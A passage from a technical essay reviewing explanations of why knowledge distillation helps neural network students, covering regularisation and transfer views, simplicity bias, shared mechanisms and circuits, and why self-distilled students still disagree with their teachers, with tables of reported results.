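| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Distillation nearly removes the weak components while keeping the strong ones. A single round with a larger penalty removes less of the weak components for the same effect on the strong ones. If the penalty leaves 0.81 of the strongest component, it leaves 0.11 of the weakest, whereas distillation leaves 0.04.

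This helps if the real pattern is mostly in the strong components, while errors in the labels affect all components about equally. Shrinking the weak components then removes more error than pattern. Too many rounds also remove the pattern, so Mobahi and colleagues expect accuracy to fall eventually. Furlanello and colleagues' networks behaved roughly this way. Successive students with 16.1 million parameters had error rates of 16.62%, 16.44% and 16.72%, although students of other sizes were still improving in the third generation.

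Without a penalty, λ is zero and the fraction is one, so the student becomes a copy of the teacher, as in Phuong and Lampert's proof. The improvement in this model therefore comes entirely from the student copying the teacher imperfectly.

### Exaggerated confidence and faster training

Even without an explicit penalty, training can favour strong components, because gradient descent learns them first and may be stopped before the weak ones are fully learned. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) argue that distillation exaggerates this bias. They report that students systematically exaggerate their teachers' confidence, and argue that the exaggerated bias can explain both this and the students' better accuracy.

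Linear regression again provides an example of the bias. If training starts from zero weights and takes very small steps, the fraction of a component learned by time t is

1 − exp(−s²t)

If two components have s² = 1 and s² = 0.1, a teacher stopped at t = 3 has learned 95% of the strong component and 26% of the weak one. A student that trains on the teacher's outputs for the same time learns 90% and 7% of them. Stopping the teacher earlier would not have given the same result, because when it had learned 90% of the strong component, it had already learned 21% of the weak one.

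On both of these accounts, the student ends up with a better solution. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) instead attributes the benefit to an easier optimisation problem, and concludes that distillation speeds up optimisation but does not improve generalisation. The paper proves that distillation fits a good student asymptotically faster than training without a teacher when the student is a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after a few examples at a time. For a problem in which a simple matrix must approximate a given one, it identifies conditions under which gradient descent also converges strictly faster with distillation.

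One possible reason that distillation speeds up training is that the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than labels. Suppose that 70% of images of a certain kind show a cat, and that the student already gives each of them the ideal probability of 0.7. With labels, the gradient on the cat logit is −0.3 for images labelled "cat" and 0.7 for the rest. These average to zero, but each step still moves the student away from 0.7. If the student instead learns from a teacher that gives each image a probability of 0.7, the gradient is zero on every image.

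The teacher's knowledge still matters on this view. Fang and colleagues describe an analysis by Menon and colleagues (2021) in which soft targets help because they vary less than labels. In that analysis, a good teacher's probabilities must be close to the true ones, though it need not be the most accurate teacher. A teacher that gave every cat a 0.5 probability of being a cat would provide equally steady targets but lead the student to the wrong answer.

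If distillation only made training faster, a student trained without a teacher should catch up given enough time. This seems to happen in language modelling, as the earlier results on distillation scaling laws suggest. But in Beyer and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the network trained on labels did not catch up, so faster training cannot fully explain the benefit of distillation there.

### A control with an uninformative teacher

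The accounts so far explain how a student could improve without copying its teacher much, and Mason-Williams and colleagues tested how much students do copy. Their study, revised in 2026, covers 4,189 trained models, nine architectures and seven data sets of images, sound and text. For most settings they trained three teachers, then ten students per teacher for each training condition. The weight α on the teacher was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the temperature was 1 except in experiments on temperature.

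They compared distillation with the two controls described earlier, the independent student and the uniform control. The uniform control's "teacher" gives every class the same probability, so this control amounts to label smoothing.

They measured similarity to the teacher in four ways: the distance between the two networks' probabilities, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on KL divergence), disagreement on the top answer, and disagreement on the order of all the classes. They counted a gain over both controls as transfer only if it was significant on most of these measures. They used a paired test that matched students by random seed, and corrected it for the number of measures.

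The table shows the results for the first teacher in ten settings. Accuracy is the highest mean among the three values of α. Disagreement is the percentage of test inputs on which student and teacher gave different top answers, with α = 0.9 for the distilled students. An arrow means the student was smaller than the teacher. "Augmented" means the teacher and students trained on randomly altered images.

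| Data and networks | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, distilled | Accuracy, uniform | Disagreement, independent | Disagreement, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, augmented, ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 19.6 | 13.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
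| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 26.4 | 23.5 |
| Spoken commands, VGGish | 87.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| City sounds, VGGish | 79.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Shakespeare, Nano-GPT | 57.4 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Shakespeare, Nano-GPT → Pico-GPT | 57.1 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 25.2 | 21.4 |

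The uniform control was the most accurate in six settings and distillation in four, including ImageNet and both language settings. Most differences were small. On spoken commands, distillation raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while targets with no information about any teacher raised it by 2.2. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation works more as a data-dependent regulariser than as a way of transferring knowledge.

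Transfer varied with how well the teacher fitted its training data. On ordinary Tiny ImageNet, the ResNet-50 teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, with almost complete confidence. At temperature 1 its soft targets were nearly identical to the labels, so the students had little to learn from them. With augmented images, the teacher was less confident in its answers during training, and distillation reduced disagreement by six points. The absence of transfer on ordinary Tiny ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of what students would learn from more informative targets.

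Mason-Williams and colleagues report that raising the temperature, the usual remedy, reduced transfer. Whether it does depends on the measure. With α = 0.9, Pico-GPT disagreed with its teacher on 21.4% of characters at temperature 1 and on 24.5% at temperature 4, but its ranking of all the characters became more like the teacher's. On ImageNet, a temperature of 2 brought the students' probabilities closer to the teacher's while increasing disagreement on the top answer.

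### Whether errors transfer more readily

Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that when distillation made students more like their teachers, agreement usually rose most on inputs the teacher got wrong. Relative to the better control, agreement for Nano-GPT rose by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. With augmented Tiny ImageNet, agreement rose by about 12 points on the teacher's errors, far more than on its correct answers.

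They explain this by the gradient. With teacher probability p and student probability q for a wrong class, the gradient on that class's logit at temperature 1 is q − αp, so the teacher's term raises the student's logit for that class in proportion to p. The formula shows how errors can pass to the student, but not that they pass more readily than correct answers, because the teacher's correct answers also affect the gradient.

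A simpler reason to expect the imbalance is that agreement is already high where the teacher is right, so it has less room to rise. If the teacher and an independent student are equally accurate, the number of inputs that only the teacher gets right equals the number that only the student gets right. The two networks disagree on all of these inputs, so at most half of their disagreements can be on inputs the teacher gets right.

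On the house numbers, the two networks disagreed on 4.5% of images, and the teacher was right on 95.2%. Agreement on the images the teacher got right was therefore already at least 97.6%, and could rise by no more than 2.4 points. On the images the teacher got wrong, it could rise by at least 47 points. A student that closed the same fraction of the gap to its teacher in both groups would therefore show a much larger rise in agreement on the images the teacher got wrong.

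Mason-Williams and colleagues define the asymmetry as a difference between raw increases in agreement, which does not account for how much agreement could still increase. It would be fairer to compare the fraction of disagreements that distillation removed among the teacher's correct predictions with the fraction it removed among the incorrect ones. For Nano-GPT, these fractions would be about equal if the independent student already agreed with the teacher on roughly 90% of the characters the teacher got right. The published overall rates imply only that this figure was at least 79%, so they do not show whether errors transferred more readily.

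The ceiling probably does not explain every case. With Pico-GPT at temperature 4, the largest rise was 2.20 points where the teacher was wrong and 0.11 where it was right. For the fractions to be equal, the independent student would need to have agreed with the teacher on about 97% of the characters the teacher got right. That seems unlikely, because the two networks disagreed on a quarter of all characters.

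Another experiment shows that a student can inherit a specific error. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a Nano-GPT teacher on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". When completing "th", the teacher produced "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Independent students averaged 106 for "tha" and 665 for "the", while students distilled with α = 0.9 averaged 436 and 344. The uniform control produced "tha" at most 127 times on average. This is good evidence of transfer, but the experiment does not compare the transfer of errors with that of correct behaviour.

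### The reply from the transfer side

Defenders of transfer can accept that soft targets regularise a student and still argue that this is only part of the explanation. Smoother targets cannot explain how Hinton and colleagues' student recognised 3s without training on any, or why Ojha and colleagues' students became less sensitive to colour when their teacher had colour training. The uniform control shows that students can gain accuracy without copying the teacher, but it does not rule out copying by distilled students. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' results, distillation brought students significantly closer to their teachers on spoken commands, augmented Tiny ImageNet and Shakespeare, for all three teachers and at every weight.

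If the label-smoothing account were right and a teacher mainly provided smooth targets, training the teacher with label smoothing should not harm its students. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that it does harm them, even when it makes the teacher more accurate. In one experiment, using label smoothing instead of dropout, another regulariser, slightly improved the teacher, to an error rate of 0.59%. But its student had an error rate of 0.91%, much worse than the student of a teacher trained with dropout. A likely reason is that label smoothing removes some of the information about which classes resemble one another.

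There are also limits to how well bad teachers work. Yuan and colleagues also trained their students on labels, which could correct much of what a bad teacher got wrong. Furlanello and colleagues distilled a small network with an error rate of 30.05% into a DenseNet. The student did better than its teacher, with an error rate of 24.93%, but ordinary training would have given 17.69%. If distillation only regularised the student, one would not expect it to raise the error rate this much.

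Transfer might even explain why some students outperform their teachers. *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) proposes that each generation inherits knowledge from the previous one and learns more from the data. This explanation fits students that also train on labels, but Furlanello and colleagues' DenseNets did better without labels, so their additional knowledge cannot have come from them.

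If each generation inherits from the last, successive networks should share some errors, and averaging their predictions should help less than averaging those of unrelated networks. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) reports that ensembles of successive generations perform worse than ensembles of independently trained networks. Inherited errors could explain this result, but so could weaker individual networks.

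## The view that the student is free to pick its own mechanisms

Wu and colleagues think that when several rules fit the teacher's outputs about equally well, as on the farm where every cow stands on grass, simplicity bias determines which one the student learns. They therefore expect the student to learn mainly the simplest mechanism in the distillation data, whether or not the teacher uses it. They cite earlier findings that distilled students seldom repeat their teachers' errors, a result they consider unlikely if both networks relied on the same features.

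On this view, the student may match its teacher almost perfectly on the distillation data, which is more copying than the regularisation view allows, but such a match doesn't show what the student would do on other data. Wu and colleagues cite mathematical work on recovering the hidden factors behind a data set, which shows that two models can produce the same outputs on the data while depending on different factors. They also suggest that a student that outperforms its teacher may have learned a mechanism the teacher lacks.

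### What counts as a mechanism

Wu and colleagues define a mechanism by a network's behaviour, not its internal parts. Their definition builds on *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022), which assumes that independent factors, such as an animal's shape and the background, generate each image. A process g turns the factors' values, z, into an image, g(z), and each image must come from only one z. Changing one factor and generating the image again produces a counterfactual input. For example, changing the background can turn a cow on grass into the same cow on a beach.

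Lubana and colleagues call a network invariant to a factor if random changes to that factor do not increase its average loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same factors.

The factors in a photograph are not labeled, so Lubana and colleagues added a known one to photographs from CIFAR-10, a small box whose position depended on the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on a data set in which 60% of the images had the box, then trained it further on 2,500 images without boxes. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of ordinary further training at a low learning rate with that of a method they designed to change the mechanism. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it is the class that the box indicates.

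| | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Right box, random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Method for changing the mechanism | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on images without boxes. The counterfactual images show that the first network still relies on the box whenever there is one, and that the second ignores it.

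Wu and colleagues' definition applies to one example at a time. Let I be a set of factors. A network f uses mechanism I on the example with factors z if

f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that has the same values as z for the factors in I

The factors in I are enough to determine the output, however the others change. Taken literally, this definition allows too many mechanisms. If shape alone determines the output, then shape and background together also determine it, and the set of all factors satisfies the definition for every network. The definition is useful only if no factor can be removed from I without leaving the output undetermined.

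Even then, there may be more than one such set. Suppose a network answers "yes" if a or b is true:

| a | b | Output | Smallest sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | {a} and {b} |
| True | False | Yes | {a} |
| False | True | Yes | {b} |
| False | False | No | {a, b} |

When both are true, either one is enough, so it makes no sense to ask which one the network "really" used on that example.

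Tests that change one factor at a time can also give the wrong result in this case. Lubana and colleagues argue that such tests are sufficient, because a network that is invariant to each of two factors must be invariant to changes in both. That is true if the data include every combination of factors. But if a network answers "cow" when it detects either a cow's shape or grass, changing only the shape or only the background in photographs of cows on grass leaves the answer the same, so the network would seem to use neither. Wu and colleagues' definition avoids this mistake because it lets all the factors outside I change together.

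A teacher and student can use the same factors but compute different functions. For example, a teacher that computes x₁ and a student that computes −x₁ both depend only on x₁. For transfer to succeed, Wu and colleagues therefore require the teacher and student to give the same outputs on counterfactual inputs, not just to share a mechanism. Real networks never match exactly, so in practice the researchers measure accuracy and KL divergence on these inputs.

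### An example with two features

A linear student shows how a perfect match can hide a different mechanism. Suppose the input has two features and the teacher's output is simply x₁, so its weights are (1, 0). In all the distillation data, x₂ = x₁. A student with weights w₁ and w₂ then matches the teacher on every example if

w₁ + w₂ = 1

The teacher's weights satisfy this equation, but so do (0, 1) and infinitely many others. The training algorithm determines which of these the student learns. Because the two features are always equal in training, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so a student that starts from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½). On the input (1, −1), which breaks the correlation, the teacher's output is 1 and the student's is 0.

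The student's final weights also depend on its starting weights. A student that starts at (0.4, −0.4) ends at (0.9, 0.1), much closer to the teacher, because the same training adds ½ to each weight.

The student relies more on the second feature if that feature has larger values. If x₂ = 10·x₁, each step changes w₂ ten times as much as w₁, and the student ends at (1/101, 10/101). On the training input (1, 10), its output is

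1/101 + 100/101 = 1

so 100/101 of the output comes from a feature that the teacher ignores. On (1, 0), where the teacher's output is still 1, the student's is about 0.01.

One more example can be enough to recover the teacher's weights. If x₂ = x₁ in the original examples, adding the input (1, −1) with the teacher's output of 1 gives a second equation, w₁ − w₂ = 1, and only the teacher's weights satisfy both equations.

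But the student may need a long time to learn from a rare example. Suppose 99 of 100 training examples are (1, 1) and one is (1, −1). By the formula given earlier for gradient descent with very small steps, at t = 3 the student has learned 99.7% of what it can from the common example but only 5.8% of what it can from the rare one. Its weights are then about (0.53, 0.47). It reaches 95% on the rare example only at about t = 150.

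The correlation also has to be exact. For example, the teacher outputs 1 and 2 on the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and by the transfer view's uniqueness argument, only the weights (1, 0) produce those outputs. The two views therefore agree about linear students but differ on whether real distillation data vary enough to separate the features.

Lubana and colleagues looked for signs of a network's mechanism in its weights. They conjecture that if the loss rises along the straight line between two trained networks' weights, even after the units are reordered to match, the networks must use different mechanisms. They acknowledge that networks can also use different mechanisms when the loss does not rise. Every point on the line between (1, 0) and (½, ½) fits the distillation data perfectly, although the two ends respond differently to x₂.

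### Why networks learn the simpler feature

Real networks may rely on two features much less evenly than the linear student with weights (½, ½). Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is negative for one class and positive for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

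Shah and colleagues' first data set had one simple feature and 49 complex five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised some of them in the test data. Randomising all 49 complex features had no effect on how well the networks separated the classes, but randomising the simple one reduced their performance to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was removed.

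They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four well-known convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs hardly changed their outputs, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

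The bias can reduce accuracy even on new data like the training data. In another test, the simple feature predicted only 95% of labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. Six networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They had classified more than 98% of the training examples correctly, presumably by memorising many of the exceptions. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples made networks use the complex features.

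Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer develops this bias on a similar data set. The first steps of training may explain why. With labels of 1 and −1 and small random weights, gradient descent changes the weights on a feature roughly in proportion to the average of the feature times the label. If the simple feature equals the label, this average is 1. If a feature instead has three bands, with one class at 0 and the other equally often at −1 and 1, the average is 0, because the products are zero for the first class and cancel for the second. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) attributes the difference in gradients to this product of feature and label. The network therefore learns the simple feature first, and once that feature predicts the labels, little error remains from which to learn the other.

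Later studies found that other properties of a feature also matter. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is. The experimenters controlled availability by amplifying the feature, much like the factor of 10 in the linear example. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts*, networks that classified textures relied on a few coarse patterns in the image even though the more numerous fine patterns predicted the label better. Availability and predictiveness are hard to separate completely, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to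 the true label.

The evidence for simplicity bias has limits. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of extreme bias use partly artificial data, because it is hard to say what the features of ordinary photographs are. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several definitions of simplicity that are not equivalent. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may instead be biased towards patterns that are common in the data, which happen to be simple. The bias is also not inevitable, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding networks that do use the photograph in Shah and colleagues' joined images.

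### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation of when a network will give up a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a model and whatever corrections its predictions need. For a model with a description length of L bits that wastes D bits per example, the total cost over N examples, apart from a constant, is

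L + N·D

A shortcut has a small L but usually a larger D than a more complex feature. With little data the shortcut is cheaper overall, and the complex feature becomes cheaper when N exceeds

(L_complex − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_complex)

For example, suppose that detecting grass takes 200 bits and wastes 0.30 bits per photograph, while detecting the shape of a cow takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The network should switch from grass to shape after 1,800/0.25, or 7,200 photographs. If detecting grass wasted only 0.06 bits per photograph, it should switch after 180,000. If grass predicted the label as well as shape did, as on the farm, the denominator would be zero and the network would never switch.

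Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The network had to tell whether a digit was below or above 5, and the digit's colour also predicted the answer, though less reliably. Across all their experiments, including some with a different kind of shortcut, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, their estimate of L depends on how quickly a network learns the feature, so the theory predicts when networks will switch but does not explain why one feature is easier to learn than another. Real networks also switched gradually, not suddenly as the theory predicts.

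More data did not always help. In the experiments with the other shortcut, each image had a watermark, and the digit and watermark together predicted the label better than the digit alone. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise many patterns. Networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermark when they had more.

Shah and colleagues and Marty and colleagues both trained their networks on labels. A teacher's soft targets should make a student less likely to rely on shortcuts, because grass poorly predicts how confident the teacher is about each cow. In Marty and colleagues' terms, soft targets should raise the shortcut's D relative to that of the teacher's feature, so the student would switch to the teacher's feature with less data. This advantage shrinks when the teacher is so confident that its soft targets are almost the same as labels.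 In Wu and colleagues' experiments, students never learned a harder task when an easy cue always matched the label, which suggests that soft targets are not always enough.

### Sharing behaviour and sharing parts

Two networks that respond in the same way to every counterfactual input share a mechanism in Wu and colleagues' sense, even if they compute their responses differently. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) examined mechanisms in the other sense, as internal computations, by comparing the internal parts of teachers and students.

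Their main teacher was GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and the student was DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million parameters. Each layer in both models has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position. They repeated parts of the study with BERT and its student DistilBERT, and with the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B and its student Minitron, which has half as many layers.

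The models had to continue a series of numbers embedded in text such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams measured performance by the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given. They then disabled one component at a time by replacing its activity with its average on scrambled prompts. If performance fell by at least 20%, they kept the component as part of the model's circuit for the task. Disabling everything outside the circuit reduced performance by only about 19% in GPT-2 and 20% in DistilGPT2. Disabling the circuit removed the preference for the correct number. GPT-2's logit difference fell from 6.12 to −0.28, and DistilGPT2's from 3.75 to −0.31.

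Haskins and Adams worked out each head's role from which words it attended to. They checked the roles by transferring activity between runs and by testing what information they could read out at each layer. Three of the teacher's important heads had clear counterparts in the student. The table shows how much disabling each one changed performance.

| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
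| Attends to earlier similar items | −27.8% | No counterpart |
| Detects the numbers | −33.2% | −87.7% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | −41.6% | −72.8% |
| Finds the next number | −34.9% | −77.6% |

DistilGPT2 had apparently merged two of GPT-2's MLP blocks. Its block 4 resembled the teacher's blocks 9 and 10, which both help to compute the next number, with similarity scores of 0.63 and 0.69 out of 1. The student had no close match for the teacher's block 8, which pushed the answer towards repeating the last number. Disabling that block slightly improved the teacher, so the student may have lost nothing by dropping it. DistilBERT, like DistilGPT2, had no attention head for earlier similar items.

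Blocks with similar activity sometimes played different roles in the teacher and the student. Disabling the final MLP block in BERT reduced performance by 76.7%. The corresponding block in DistilBERT had activity similar to that of BERT's block (a similarity of 0.93), but disabling it reduced the student's performance by only 5.0%.

Students depended more heavily on single components in all three pairs. The next table gives the average loss of performance from disabling one component.

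| Pair | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama and Minitron | 0.8% | 2.2% |

Haskins and Adams conclude that distillation makes students less robust. But each student has half as many layers as its teacher, and therefore half as many components. If the losses from disabling each component added up to the same total in both models, the student's average loss would be twice the teacher's. That would account for most of the difference in the Llama pair and well over half of it in the BERT pair, but only about a third in the GPT-2 pair. The study also has no independent students, so a small model trained on text without a teacher might be just as fragile. The disabling experiments did not test unusual inputs either, and a model that depends on a few components does not necessarily fail on them.

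A teacher and student can score high on the study's overall measure of alignment and still behave differently. The measure matches each teacher component to the most similar student component, reduces each pair's similarity for any difference in importance, and averages the results. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.945 on series of digits and 0.940 on series of number words. Yet on number words, the teacher strongly favoured the correct continuation (a logit difference of 3.81), while the student favoured repeating the last word (−1.64).

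## Why students with enough capacity still disagree with their teachers

DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as GPT-2, so it may have failed on number words because it was too small. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so a lack of capacity can't explain their disagreements. Yet in the experiments below, self-distilled students give a different top answer from their teachers on between a seventh and a quarter of new photographs.

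Students with enough capacity may still disagree with their teachers for two likely reasons. The first is that the distillation data may not determine the teacher's function. For example, if every cow in the data stands on grass, a student could match a teacher that recognizes cows by recognizing grass instead. The second is that training may fail to make the student match the teacher even on the distillation data, because gradient descent settles on weights that match less closely than the teacher's own weights would.

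Training can fail even in a network with a single unit. Suppose the teacher computes max(0, x) and the student computes a · max(0, w·x), with a and w to be learned from the inputs 1 and 2. Any student that matches the teacher on these two inputs has a positive w and a·w = 1, so it matches the teacher on every input. But a student that starts at w = −1 outputs zero on both training inputs, and small changes to its weights don't change that, so the gradient is zero and the student never learns. A student that starts at a = 1 and w = 0.1 learns to match the teacher exactly.

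### Agreement on digits and photographs

Stanton and colleagues first showed a case in which the student does copy its teacher. They trained the teacher, a small convolutional network called LeNet-5, on only 200 handwritten digits so that it would make many errors, and its accuracy was 84% to 86%. They then distilled it into a student with the same architecture, using the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 images from EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters. With enough images, the student gave the teacher's top answer on over 99% of test digits. The teacher got about 15% of those digits wrong, so the student must have reproduced nearly all of its errors.

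The same approach worked much less well on CIFAR-100 when the teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers. The distillation data was enlarged with synthetic images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-100. The student's agreement with the teacher on test images rose with the number of synthetic images but stayed below 80%.

Students disagree with their teachers across several architectures and data sets. Agreement was at most 85% with VGG networks on CIFAR-100 and between 80% and 90% with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Students that classified film reviews as positive or negative agreed with their teachers on 86% to 91% of reviews. When the teacher was an ensemble, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. Capacity can still matter for very small students. In Agarwal and colleagues' jet-tagging study, the shallowest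 students moved least towards their teacher.

### Whether the data are to blame

If the distillation data do not fully determine the teacher's function, more varied data should improve agreement. Stanton and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a teacher that averaged five ResNet-56 networks. The student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images when it was distilled at a temperature of 4 with the same flips and crops used to train the teacher. Adding blends of two photographs improved agreement the most, but only to 86%. Adding random noise or pictures of house numbers made the student worse in every respect.

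Even the 86% agreement overstates how much the student copied from its teacher. Students distilled from a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from both networks being right.

Students may also disagree with their teachers because they are distilled on the teacher's own training images. The teacher has already fitted the labels of those images, so its outputs on them may not be typical of its outputs on new images. In one test of this explanation, teachers were trained on half of CIFAR-100 and distilled using the same half, the unused half, or both. The unused half gave higher fidelity than the teacher's half but lower accuracy, probably because the teacher is nearly always right on its own training images, while on new images the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.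 Using both halves combined the advantages, but the best agreement between student and teacher was still only about 85%.

### Whether training is to blame

The next test was whether students matched their teachers on the distillation data themselves. The table shows agreement on those data for ResNet-56 students.

| Distillation data | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with flips and crops | Almost 100% |
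| With 50,000 synthetic images added | 95% |
| With rotation, vertical flips or colour changes | 80% to 90% |
| With all three changes combined | As low as 60% |

The 60% figure is for self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so the student could have represented the teacher perfectly. Students trained with all three changes agreed with the teacher on new images more often than some students that had matched it better in training. More varied training data give the student more information about the teacher's function but also make that function harder to fit.

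Stanton and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the difficulty of optimisation. The first row of the table suggests that the data matter too. When flips and crops were the only augmentations, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly in training but still disagreed with them on many new images, so their training data evidently did not fully determine the teacher's function.

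The clearest evidence that training fails comes from the smaller ResNet-20, which could not match a teacher with the same architecture even when training included flipped and cropped images. After the usual 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the distillation data. After 5,000 passes it agreed on 83.3%, and only about two points of the increase came after the first 1,000. At that rate, a perfect match would take more than 30,000 further passes. Adam, another common training algorithm, did worse.

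They then moved the student's starting point towards the teacher. If θ_T stands for the teacher's final weights and θ_R for random ones, the student started at

θ = λ θ_T + (1 − λ) θ_R

With λ at 0.25 or less, the student still matched the teacher poorly after training. At λ = 0.375, the loss fell to its lowest possible value and agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The student was therefore able to match the teacher closely, but gradient descent found a close match only when it started near one, just as the single-unit student succeeds only if w starts above zero.

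This is no remedy in practice, because a student of a different size cannot start near the teacher's final weights, and anyone who has an identical student could simply copy them. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not help. Over ten runs, students with those weights agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with other random weights. Their internal activity was slightly more like the teacher's, but their outputs were no closer. (A common origin matters more in some later experiments on the transfer of hidden traits.)

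The 77.2% on new images is also close to the 78.95% on the distillation data, so for ResNet-20, most of the disagreement on new images seems to be already present at the end of training.

*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* reports that students trained on their teacher's internal features ended up closer to its probabilities than students trained on its logits. This is another sign that training a student to match outputs directly can miss the closest match it could reach. The study compared the students at temperature 1, which may have favoured the feature-trained ones if the logit-trained ones were trained at a higher temperature.

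### Whether longer training is enough

Beyer and colleagues also think that a teacher's full function is harder to fit than fixed labels, but they are more optimistic about long training. With their recipe of identical crops, blended images and many passes over the data, students eventually matched the teacher's test accuracy on four datasets of flowers, pets, food and scenes. The students did not overfit even after a million passes. On ImageNet, the Shampoo optimizer needed 1,200 passes to match the accuracy that Adam reached in 4,800. Starting from pre-trained weights helped in short runs but reduced accuracy in the longest.

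The numbers of passes in the two studies can't be compared directly because the data sets differ in size. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 5,000 passes process 250 million images. The longest ImageNet run made 9,600 passes through 1.28 million images, which is 12.3 billion in total, or 49 times as many. Stanton and colleagues may therefore have stopped too early to see the full benefit of long training.

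An accurate student can still disagree with its teacher. The student's and teacher's accuracies on ImageNet guarantee agreement on only 65.3% of images. Stanton and colleagues also tried identical inputs, blended images and longer training. These measures made students more accurate, but their probabilities still differed greatly from the teacher's.

### Fidelity when data are scarce

In most of these experiments, the student had at least as much data as the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* instead trained teachers on a full data set and students on part of it. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, where teacher and student had the same architecture.

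| Share of data | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy with distillation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | 22.2 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | 69.9 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | 74.4 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4 | 76.5 | 2.1 |

Label smoothing added less than a percentage point at every size, so that kind of regularisation cannot explain these gains. Replacing the teacher's soft targets with its top answers reduced the gains, especially when data were scarce.

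Across data sets and sizes, students that gained more accuracy over students trained on labels also gained more fidelity. Fidelity never reached 100%, but the study concludes that most of the benefit is associated with closer alignment to the teacher. With full data sets, by contrast, a closer match sometimes reduced accuracy.

Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a gap in accuracy limits how often two networks can agree. A teacher trained on all the data would be about 74.4% accurate. Of the students trained on a tenth of the data, the one trained on labels could agree with that teacher on at most 61% of test images, and the distilled one on at most 86%. Anything that made the student this much more accurate would have raised the limit on agreement. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the test with the teacher's top answers that copying caused the gain.

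### Language models

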